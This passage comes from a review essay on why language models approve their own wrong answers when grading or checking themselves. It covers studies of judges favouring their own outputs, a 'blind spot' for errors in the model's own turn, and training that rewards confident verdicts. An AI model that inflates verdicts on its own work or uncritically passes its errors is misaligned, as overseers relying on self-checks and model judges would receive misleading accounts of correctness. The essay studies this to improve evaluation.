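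Leniency toward the wrong headline result is harder to excuse, because graders could have deducted from the 10 points for results, the 4 for the abstract and the 2 for a title that tells the story. GPT-6 Sol took off 5 points and GPT-6 Luna took off 6. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave the altered version exactly the same average mark as the original. They may have missed the error, or seen it and thought the items on presentation gave them no reason to deduct points.

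Alexander used one project, and elsewhere in the study found that a grader's three marks for the same submission differed by almost 4 points on average. Drops of 2 or 3 points are therefore weak evidence about any single grader. The omitted adjustment was the one smaller fault that led to larger drops, with GPT-6 Sol cutting its mark from 92 to 77 and GPT-6 Luna from 95 to 84. Both evidently compared the paper's description with the code, or at least detected that something was missing.

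### What researchers have measured in place of edit distance

The belief that almost-right answers are the hardest to grade predates these experiments, and some test designers built their tests around it. Researchers at Google and elsewhere deliberately collected "convincing wrong answers" for their benchmark, CriticBench. *Why “Almost Right” Answers Are the Hardest Test for AI*, a repost of the benchmark's appendix by @largemodels (2025), describes the method. For mathematics and common misconceptions, the researchers sampled many responses to each question and kept the most common wrong answer. If 50 of 100 responses gave the right answer, 40 gave one wrong answer and 10 gave another, they drew only from the 40. For code, they chose the solutions that passed the most tests without passing all of them.

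The popularity of a wrong answer and the share of tests a program passes are two more measures of closeness, and they can give different results from edit distance and from each other. A popular wrong answer may not resemble the right one at all. A program that passes eight tests out of ten may need one changed character or a new algorithm. The selection method also assumes that such answers are harder to judge, so it cannot be used as evidence that they are.

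Thakur and colleagues sorted answers by type of error, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* sorted them by relative error. Both results are in the same direction as the foil experiment's, but in both studies the judge graded work that was not its own.

Some studies measure edit distance but address different questions. *CROCODIL* (2026) comes closest because it combines edit distance with authorship. It had models edit code that they or other models had written, then measured the edit distance between the original and edited code, ignoring comments and formatting. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) tended to change their own code the least. They made smaller edits to it in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 7 of those 14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little difference.

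The small edits may mean that models are satisfied with their own code, or that they understand it and know exactly where to change it. *CROCODIL* measures the distance from old code to new code, not from wrong code to right code, and it doesn't record whether the model thought the original was correct.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested six models on legal citations, which have to follow the detailed rules of the *Bluebook*, a citation guide for American lawyers. It measured how far wrong citations were from the correct ones, and a typical error was dozens of character edits away. A study of self-grading on this task would therefore have few near misses to examine, even though one might expect citations to be wrong by only a comma or an abbreviation.

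The evidence that models are lenient towards near misses therefore concerns plausibility and type of error. The claim is unproved for edit distance, and it's doubtful that the results carry over. Chile is a natural hard foil for Argentina, but an unrelated foil could hardly be farther from Argentina in edit distance than Chile is. Kumaran and colleagues' three kinds of foil probably differ very little in edit distance, so the steep gradient in their results would almost disappear if plotted against it.

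Another limitation would remain even with a better measure. The gradient comes entirely from foils that GPT-4o wrote, and Kumaran and colleagues did not sort Gemma's own errors by plausibility and compare how often it accepted each group. Their experiment supports two separate claims, that Gemma accepts plausible errors more readily than implausible ones and that it accepts many of its own errors. It is reasonable to guess that the errors Gemma accepts from itself are its most plausible ones, but the experiment does not show this.

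### Is the answer key too strict?

Some near misses may be right answers that are missing from the answer key, such as "Great Britain" for "United Kingdom". A model that correctly accepted enough of these would appear lenient towards near misses.

Checkers based on fixed rules fail mostly by rejecting correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on the programs that mark answers during training. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they pass are right, but they pass only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they pass as few as 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the most common reason for rejecting these was that they used a different language, format or notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such programs on rewritten answers that were certain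 to be equivalent to the reference. In the worst category, one program rejected half of them.

The effect on a false acceptance rate is easy to calculate. Let F be the measured rate, m the share of supposedly wrong answers that are really right, and h the rate at which the grader accepts right answers. The true false acceptance rate is then

f = (F − m × h) / (1 − m).

In the main experiment, Gemma accepted 68% of its own answers that were marked wrong, with h at 98%. If 38.5% of the answers marked wrong were in fact right, as in the audit, Gemma's true rate of accepting wrong answers would be 49%. Another study in the review built a set of wrong answers from a model's mistakes and found that 16.4% of them were correct. With that figure, Gemma's true rate would be 62%.

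Neither figure comes from TriviaQA, but results from Kumaran and colleagues put a rough limit on how many of Gemma's supposed errors there were right answers. They used GPT-4o to mark the answers and compared its marks with exact text matching. The two methods agreed on 93.2% of Gemma's 7,227 first answers and disagreed on about 490. GPT-4o marked roughly 1,760 answers wrong. Even if every disagreement were a right answer that GPT-4o had marked wrong, 28% of the supposed errors would be right, and Gemma would still have accepted 56% of the rest. This limit does not cover right answers that both methods rejected, such as a valid alternative name missing from the key. Still, a strict key does not seem to explain most of Gemma's leniency on trivia.

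Mislabelled foils cannot easily explain the gradient across foils either. About 30% of the hard foils counted as wrong would have to be right to bring their acceptance rate down from 31% to the 2% for unrelated foils. GPT-4o scored no more than 8% of any kind of foil as right. But GPT-4o also wrote the foils, so it may have missed some that were accidentally right. Having a person read a few hundred hard foils would be a better check.

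On some tasks, near misses are rare, so the objection matters little. In Najar and colleagues' picture puzzles, most wrong answers were far in meaning from the target, and the pattern was similar under other styles of prompt. They conclude that the models usually failed at an earlier stage, by picking out the wrong clues in the image. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, correcting mistakes in the official key changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.53 percentage points. Ignoring italics and small capitals raised every model's score, but the scores remained far from perfect.

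Code is more exposed, since a vague description can make a reasonable solution fail its tests. Crupi and colleagues attributed 27% of the false acceptances they inspected to ambiguous requirements, and they do not regard these as real failures by the judges. If the same share applied to GPT-4 Turbo's false acceptances on Java, dropping those cases would lower its false acceptance rate from 50% to about 42%.

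The under-specified answers in Thakur and colleagues' study are the most open to dispute. Whether "Edward" is acceptable for "Edward VI" depends on how much precision the question demands, and two careful people might mark it differently. A model that accepts many such answers may be applying a looser standard than the answer key's rather than overlooking errors.

Answer keys can also be too loose, which hides leniency. *Checking the Checkers* describes a program that accepts any answer off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. If the right answer is 12,000 and the model writes 12,001, the program marks it correct. If the model then approves 12,001 when grading itself, that counts as a correct acceptance, and the false acceptance rate omits one of the nearest misses in the data.

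One response is to vary how strict the key is, as *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) does for numerical answers. It normally accepts values within 1% of the key, with a wider tolerance for quantities that magnify small differences in the inputs. It counts a wrong answer as a near miss if every quantity is within 5% of the key. Multiplying the tolerance by five therefore turns the numerical near misses into right answers. No two models swapped places in the ranking after this change.

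This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but loosening the answer key could not settle whether a self-grader is lenient. It removes near misses from the wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate would fall whether the key had been too strict or the model too lenient. Someone still has to decide whether being 3% off is a mistake for the quantity in question. Planting errors in correct code largely avoids this problem, because tests can show whether the change broke anything. Some random mutations may have changed nothing that matters. If so, a judge was right to accept them, and the true false acceptance rate for single bugs is even lower than the 12% ceiling suggests.

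## Does it matter that the wrong answer is the model's own?

Gemma 3 27B accepted its own trivia errors more often than plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Authorship may partly explain this, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of authorship. Studies with tighter controls give mixed results. Models that read medical images clearly accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, while some other tests find a small preference for a model's own work, or none.

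### Why raw comparisons mislead

Suppose that models A and B each judge 100 of A's wrong answers and 100 of B's.

| | A's errors accepted | B's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 80% | 60% |
| Grader B | 75% | 55% |

Graders A and B both accept A's errors 20 points more often than B's, so A's errors are harder to spot, and authorship plays no part in the gap. Viewed alone, A would seem to favour its own work, and B would seem self-critical because it accepts 55% of its own errors and 75% of A's. In *Hard2Verify*, all three models found a weaker model's errors easier to spot, so raw comparisons probably make strong models look biased and weak ones look strict with themselves.

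A fairer test adds up the two own-minus-other differences. Here they are +20 and −20, so they cancel out. If grader A accepted 90% of its own errors and nothing else changed, the sum would be 10 points, which would be evidence of some favouritism. With only two models, nobody can tell how much of the 10 points is due to A and how much to B. A larger set of models helps because several other models then grade each error.

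### Six models judge the same medical errors

In the most thorough test of this kind, Jin and colleagues had six models judge one another's errors on medical images. The questions often depend on a small visual detail, such as which side of the body something appears on. Another model labeled the answers by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers, and an expert who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 98.

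Removing the right answers left 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. All six models judged each one without being told who wrote it, giving 122,364 verdicts. Any verdict that accepted an answer was therefore a false acceptance.

The analysis was a mixed-effects model, which has roughly this form:

log-odds of acceptance = grader + writer + dataset + own + question + item + (question × grader)

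The grader term accounts for each model's general leniency, and the writer term for how deceptive each model's errors are on average. The "own" term applies only when the grader wrote the answer, and it has a separate value for each grader. The last three terms are baselines for each question, each judged item, and each pairing of a question with a grader. If a near miss fools all the graders because it is close to the right answer, however closeness is measured, the item baseline should absorb most of the effect and keep it out of the "own" term.

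The effect that remains in the "own" term estimates the own-error excess as an odds ratio. This table's last column applies each ratio to a grader that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models.

| Grader | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | 60% would become |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 89% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 87% |
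| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 83% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 78% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 78% |

All six ratios are well above 1, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they describe the change for a given question and answer, and the difference in overall acceptance rates is usually smaller.

The grader's beliefs could produce much of this excess without any favouritism towards its own text. If a question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture and the right answer is no, every wrong answer is "yes". A grader that had answered "yes" will probably accept that answer from anyone, and with the writer hidden it can't tell its own "yes" from another model's. A grader that had answered "no" will probably reject "yes", and every error it grades on this question comes from another model, because it made none. Over many such questions, each grader would accept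 its own errors more often than other models' errors, even though authorship made no difference to any verdict.

The baseline for each pairing of question and grader should absorb some of this effect, but probably not all, because statistical models of this type assume that such baselines are unrelated to the other terms. Here they are related, since a grader has errors of its own only on questions it got wrong. The odds ratios are therefore good evidence that these language models accept the errors they tend to make, but weaker evidence that a model would have rejected the same answer if another model had written it. This distinction hardly matters to someone who relies on a self-check, because the error gets through either way.

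### Do models favour their right answers too?

A model might also favour everything it writes, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues drew 1,200 answers with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each model on each dataset, and had all six models judge them again without being told who wrote them. The table shows how much higher each grader's acceptance rate was for its own answers, in percentage points, after adjusting for differences between graders, writers and datasets.

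| Grader | Own wrong answers | Own right answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | +36.0 | +10.0 | +26.0 (11.3 to 40.7) |
| Lingshu-7B | +18.7 | +4.8 | +13.9 (3.3 to 24.5) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | +18.1 | +8.1 | +10.0 (3.5 to 16.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +14.0 | +13.1 | +0.8 (−12.7 to 14.3) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | +13.0 | +14.0 | −1.0 (−14.4 to 12.4) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +5.8 | +12.9 | −7.1 (−21.1 to 6.9) |

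On average the graders gave their own wrong answers an extra 17.6 points and their own right answers an extra 10.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that the graders' general preference for their own answers cannot fully explain the extra points they gave their wrong ones.

This conclusion is less secure than the main result. The average difference is 7.1 points, but it falls to 3.3 without Gemma-4-E4B. Right answers also had less room for a bonus, because these models accepted at least 80% of their own right answers on every dataset. In an analysis of odds, which is less sensitive to such ceilings, no single grader showed a significant difference, and four of the six ratios were slightly below 1. MedGemma, which had the largest own-error excess in the full grid, favoured its own right answers just as much as its wrong ones. So these models' preference for their own errors is well supported, but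 it may be mostly a preference for their own answers in general.

### An eleven-by-eleven grid

A general preference of this sort should raise a model's marks whenever it grades itself. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, measured this in eleven open-weight models that answer questions about images. The models produced 158,400 conversations, and each model marked all of them, giving 1.74 million verdicts in total. The graders saw the reference answer, so this was not self-assessment in the strict sense, and any self-preference might be stronger without it.

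The resulting grid has a row for each judge and a column for each writer. To isolate favouritism, Sai Teja and colleagues calculated a residual for every cell:

residual = cell − writer's average − judge's average + overall average

The formula subtracts each judge's average, to correct for judges that are generous to everyone, and each writer's average, to correct for writers whose answers are good. All eleven models had a positive residual on their own work. The mean was 2.6 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the grid. The other ten averaged about 1.6. The formula slightly understates the mean because each model's verdicts on itself raise the averages that the formula subtracts. With eleven models, a true mean gain of 2.9 points would appear as 2.6.

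A larger problem is that the subtraction assumes all judges separate good writers from bad ones equally sharply, which could make the gains look too big. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve a mark 16 points below average, but the model judges so poorly that its marks reflect only half of any difference in quality. It will mark its own work 8 points below average and get a residual of about +8 without any favouritism. A strong model that judges sharply will mark its own good answers further above average than other judges do, which also gives a positive residual. If models that answer well also judge well, most of the residuals on own work will be positive even without favouritism. Some of the 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B may come from this effect.

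### When the preference disappears

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a case where undiscerning judges seem to have created such an effect. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

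Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. After adjustment for selection quality and judge severity, the average preference for own work was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used two adjacent scores for nearly all their ratings, and without them the preference fell to 0.00.

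Removing judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the size of the preference vary by judge. The average preference was again not significant, but the judges differed a good deal, and some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing harder questions. A set of story ingredients has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether these models would accept their own factual errors.

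In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful preference on a task that does have right answers. The benchmark tests what models know about the English and Kiswahili that young children learn in school. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash marked the short answers, and the majority verdict counted. For each judge, Lelièvre and colleagues took the answers that the other two had marked wrong and checked whether it passed them more often when they came from its own company's models. This controls well for deceptive errors, because every answer compared had failed to convince two outside judges.

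The judges had little room for favouritism, however, because they had a list of accepted answers and were told to allow only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing. All three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. Comparing companies could also hide an effect specific to one model. If a judge was lenient towards its own errors but strict with those of a smaller model from the same company, the average would hide both. The finding is reassuring about marking with a strict answer key, but it provides little evidence about how a model judges its own answer without one.

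Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, report that one judge model strongly favored replies from its own company's model, while two others were slightly harsher on theirs. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 replies to users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated every reply from 0 to 5. Gemini gave replies from Google's model an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16, a difference of 0.99 before rounding. GPT and Claude each rated their own company's replies 0.12 points lower than the other two judges did.

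These figures aren't adjusted for each judge's general leniency. Across all replies, Gemini's average rating was 4.56, GPT's was 4.05 and Claude's was 3.67. Those averages allow a rough correction if they cover the same scores as the figures for own-company replies.

| Judge | All replies, compared with the other two judges | Own company's replies, compared with the other two judges |
|---|---|---|
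| Gemini | +0.70 | +0.99 |
| GPT | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Claude | −0.64 | −0.12 |

Most of Gemini's premium was general leniency. Claude was much stricter than the other judges overall but hardly stricter on its own company's replies, so it was more lenient on them relative to its usual standard. Applying the formula from the eleven-by-eleven grid gives about +0.34 for Claude, +0.19 for Gemini and −0.04 for GPT.

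The evidence that Claude grades its own replies more harshly is therefore unconvincing, but this doesn't establish that Claude is biased towards itself. Claude gave replies from Google's model an especially low average of 2.68, and marking them down for their gentle style would also make its scores for its own replies look more lenient. With three judges, one unusual pairing can change every comparison. GPT's scores show no sign of favouritism with or without the correction. Keeman and Keeman released their own judge model as an alternative to these three, so they have a stake in how reliable the three appear.

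### Telling the model that the answer is its own

The studies above hid who wrote each answer, but an ordinary self-check usually reveals it through the wording of the prompt or the answer's place in the conversation. Chae and colleagues tested the effect of wording in a second experiment. They paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated about equally when it didn't know the source. The judge then rated each selection three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times labeled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

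The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, and false labels had as much effect as true ones. Actual authorship made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but the pattern varied. Compared with its ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher ratings under the "own" label and about the same ratings under the "other" label. GPT-5.5 did not give higher ratings under the "own" label, but gave lower ones under the "other" label. Six of the judges both raised their ratings under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

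Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 and the novelty rating by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

Neither experiment had right and wrong answers, so the rise in ratings can't be converted into a false acceptance rate. But the same effect could plausibly explain part of the gap between Gemma's own errors and the foils, which carried different labels. If a grader already has a low threshold for answering "yes", even a small effect could make it accept some errors it would otherwise reject.

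### The same error in the model's turn or the user's

Chat systems mark each stretch of text as the user's turn or the model's turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used this to present the same mistake as either the user's or the model's own. In one example, the text "The answer is 3" follows a question asking what 1 + 1 is. The model replied that the answer was actually 2 when this text was in the user's turn, but ended its turn without a correction when the text was at the start of its own turn.

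Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with simple errors, such as a number that is off by one, which is a near miss in value. It also has 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors and 448 problems with real errors from model-written solutions.

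Across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own. Two closed models also had blind spots, 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would reduce it from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors, but usually didn't start to do so unprompted. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the gain doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Measuring that false rejection rate would require running the same test on correct answers.

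The experiment tests the position of an error more than its authorship. The models hadn't written the planted errors, and Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because the label on a turn and its place in the conversation always changed together. No one asked the models to judge the answers, either. A model has reason to correct a wrong answer in a user's message, but no particular reason to continue after stating an answer itself. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to check the answer at all, rather than a decision to accept it after checking.

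Tsui also tested mathematical and factual errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest in either turn. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's would therefore have caught about one in ten of these errors at best, a much smaller benefit than the results with planted errors suggest.

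## Why would a model miss an error it came close to avoiding?

Rana's multiple-choice test suggests that when a model gives a wrong answer, it often came close to giving the right one. It seems odd that such a model would then approve its wrong answer.

There are at least five possible explanations. The model may already rate its answer above all others, or it may lack the fact that would expose the mistake. Having its earlier answer in context may bias its check. Training may have rewarded confident or agreeable verdicts. The model may also treat a small difference as no difference. More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and much of the evidence fits more than one.

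### The model already prefers its answer

The selection explanation is that models normally give the answer they rate highest, so a model's own errors are wrong answers that it rates above the right one. But it may give a very low rating to a wrong answer from another source.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks which country a footballer comes from. Belief here means the probability the model gives each answer.

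| Answer | Belief | Passes a threshold of 0.3 | Passes a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (wrong, the model's answer) | 0.48 | Yes | No |
| Argentina (right) | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Mexico (an outsider's foil) | 0.02 | No | No |
| All other countries together | 0.05 | No | No |

If the check accepts any answer with a belief above 0.3, Chile passes and Mexico fails. The model looks lenient towards its own error and strict with someone else's, although it applied the same rule to both. A threshold of 0.5 would reject Chile as well, so selection produces leniency only when the threshold is low.

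The higher threshold also rejects right answers. Suppose the model answers 100 questions with these beliefs, and its beliefs are accurate, so its favourite is right 48 times. At a threshold of 0.3 it accepts all 100 answers, for a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes it reject all 100, which reverses the two rates. No threshold can separate the 48 right answers from the 52 wrong ones, because the check uses only the probability that the model used to pick each answer, and that probability is the same for all 100.

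Selection also doesn't predict that a model will most readily accept its nearest misses, meaning errors where its belief in the right answer was high. If the model's belief in the right answer is 0.45, its belief in the wrong one can be at most 0.55. A model with a firm misconception might give the wrong answer 0.95 and the right one 0.01. With any acceptance threshold between 0.55 and 0.95, the model would reject the near miss and accept the misconception. Selection can still explain why a model accepts its own errors more often than wrong answers from another source, and it could produce an excess like the one Jin and colleagues found.

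*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, offers some evidence that models have a second-choice answer when they make an error. Models saw multiple-choice questions a second time, with a message that their earlier answer was wrong and an instruction to choose another. Four of the models supplied probabilities for the options. When these models changed their answer, they chose the option they had originally ranked second in 43.5% to 73.1% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Picking at random from three remaining options would give about 33%. The test did not measure the models' threshold, because they never judged whether their first answer was right.

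### Is the threshold low?

A check with a low threshold can accept two answers that contradict each other, as with Chile and Argentina above. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they generated ten candidate answers, asked the model separately whether each was correct, and added up the probabilities of "yes", discounting duplicates. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. It exceeded 1 on many questions, including a substantial share of those the model had answered correctly.

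Raising the threshold would have had only a limited benefit, because many answers had a confidence close to 1. Any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers would also have accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

Models seem to have different thresholds for accepting an answer. In another experiment in the LessWrong report, models could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many questions that they were likely to get wrong, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too many to the teammate that they could have answered. However, the models were deciding whether to answer, before they had an answer to check.

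### Does the check use a separate signal?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B's check of its own answer uses anything beyond the signal that selected the answer. They call a system first-order if one signal both picks the answer and sets the confidence in it. In a second-order system, a partly separate signal evaluates the finished answer. They compare the second-order case to a person recalling the wrong name and then recognising that it is wrong.

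The measure of the signal behind the answer was log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each word or piece of a word as it wrote, averaged over the answer. Among Gemma's 1,764 wrong trivia answers, log-probability predicted which ones the model would accept about as well as chance. When an accepted error was paired at random with a rejected one, the accepted error had the higher log-probability in 48% of pairs in one analysis and 53% in another. It had the higher stated confidence in 74% and 70% of pairs.

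They then recorded Gemma's internal state at the line break just after the answer in the checking prompt, and used it to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal numbers. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its state at this point can reflect the question and the answer, but not the instruction to check, which comes later. The table compares how well the probe did at layer 30 of 62 with how well a combination of other signals did, such as stated confidence and log-probability. Again, 0.5 is chance.

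| What is being predicted | Number of answers | Other signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a revised answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.958 reflects how well the probe predicts which errors Gemma will flag. The probe was trained on Gemma's verdicts, so this figure does not show that Gemma detects the errors it accepts. Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. These results suggest that Gemma's verdict is largely determined before it reads the request for one.

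The probe's score of 0.614 is more relevant to whether the model could have avoided the error. It means that Gemma's internal state carries some information, though weak, about which errors the model can fix. Its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict carry almost none. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a similar result, with 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the other signals.

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that the state at the line break can drive the verdict. When they replaced the network's internal representations of the answer's words with uninformative averages, Gemma's sensitivity (d') fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the original state at the line break, at layer 30, raised it to 0.89. Removing only that state from an intact network made no difference, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

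These results count against the simplest selection model, in which the model checks an answer using the same score that selected it. So do Wang and Stengel-Eskin's data. Among ten candidates, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Some of the mismatches may mean little, since when several answers score close to 1, tiny differences determine which one ranks first.

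Selection could still matter, because log-probability is a poor measure of a model's confidence in an answer. If a model splits its probability between "UK" and "United Kingdom", each wording scores lower than the two combined. A better measure would be how often the model gives the same answer, in any wording, when asked repeatedly. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question, but used them to estimate how often Gemma answers correctly.

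They also argue, too strongly, that a first-order system could never conclude that it was wrong, since its confidence is always highest for the answer it chose. In the footballer case, a belief of 0.48 in Chile means that Chile is probably wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Such a system can't, however, prefer a different answer. Gemma did revise its answers, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random variation can't explain the gain, because Gemma always chose the most likely next word, but a change of prompt could have altered the ranking of answers even without a separate evaluation.

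### The check lacks the same knowledge

If a model hasn't learned where the footballer comes from, it has little basis for rejecting "Chile". On this explanation, the same missing fact causes both the error and the failure to catch it. The model should then accept a plausible wrong answer whoever wrote it, and stop accepting it once it has the fact.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin found some support for this. The total confidence that Qwen3-8B gave to its ten candidates was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly. They call this suggestibility, meaning that a model with little knowledge of a topic becomes more confident in a claim because someone has presented it. But on some questions it got wrong, the total was near 0, so the model rejected nearly all the candidates. They also used wrong answers as a stand-in for ignorance, but a model can be wrong because of a firm misconception.

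*Hard2Verify* suggests that ignorance isn't always specific to the model that made the error. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in other models' solutions. If Gemini's errors came from gaps in knowledge that only Gemini had, GPT-5 should have found them easier to catch. Some errors may be hard for any current checker of that kind.

Other results show that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The models in Tsui's experiments corrected many planted errors in the user's turn but left the same errors uncorrected in their own, so they had the knowledge needed to fix them. In Gemma, the direction the probe used to predict verdicts was almost perpendicular to the direction that tracked how reliably the model could retrieve the answer (cosine 0.007), so the verdict isn't just a measure of that reliability.

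Training results also suggest that checking solutions is partly a separate skill from producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and at checking other models' solutions too. Training only on producing solutions improved checking little and sometimes made it worse. Practice at checking probably teaches some mathematics as well, which could explain part of the improvement.

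Ignorance also does not explain leniency toward near misses in Rana's sense well, because a model that can pick Argentina from four options has at least some of the relevant knowledge. If ignorance were the main cause, models should be more lenient on questions where they cannot pick out the right answer.

### The earlier answer steers the check

A model may accept an answer partly because it has already committed to it in the conversation. If so, hiding the earlier answer, or presenting it as someone else's, should make the model more willing to reject it.

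In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and could also include advice from a fictitious second model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank or in agreement, Gemma never changed it. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so under those conditions it kept its errors too.

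Part of this difference is due to chance, because Gemma generated its words with some randomness and, with the first answer hidden, was in effect answering the question again. Gemma also had to choose an answer rather than judge whether one was correct, so the 19-point gap is not a difference in false acceptance rates.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a closer parallel from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026). They found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when a user supplied the same answer.

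Tsui looked for the internal source of this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, Tsui took the average difference between its internal states when an error was in its own turn and when the same error was in the user's turn. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error shifted its state toward the one for a user's error. Larger shifts generally led the models to correct more errors, while random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect. Very large shifts could reduce corrections, though, and Llama's success rate on the trivial questions dropped from 48.6% to 27.3% at the largest setting.

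Adding "Wait" also led models to correct themselves, but it hardly moved the state in this direction. There seem to be at least two ways to start a correction, and only one involves whose turn the error is in.

Sight of the earlier conversation isn't necessary for leniency. Jin and colleagues' models were lenient even in fresh conversations.

### Training rewards confidence

After a language model has learned to continue text, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. If people or automated graders prefer confident answers, this training could make the model too ready to approve its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models, which score answers during such training, often favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

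Even a reward for correct verdicts can have this effect. Suppose that 70% of the answers that look a certain way to the model are right, and that it says "yes" to them with probability p. If each correct verdict earns one point, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

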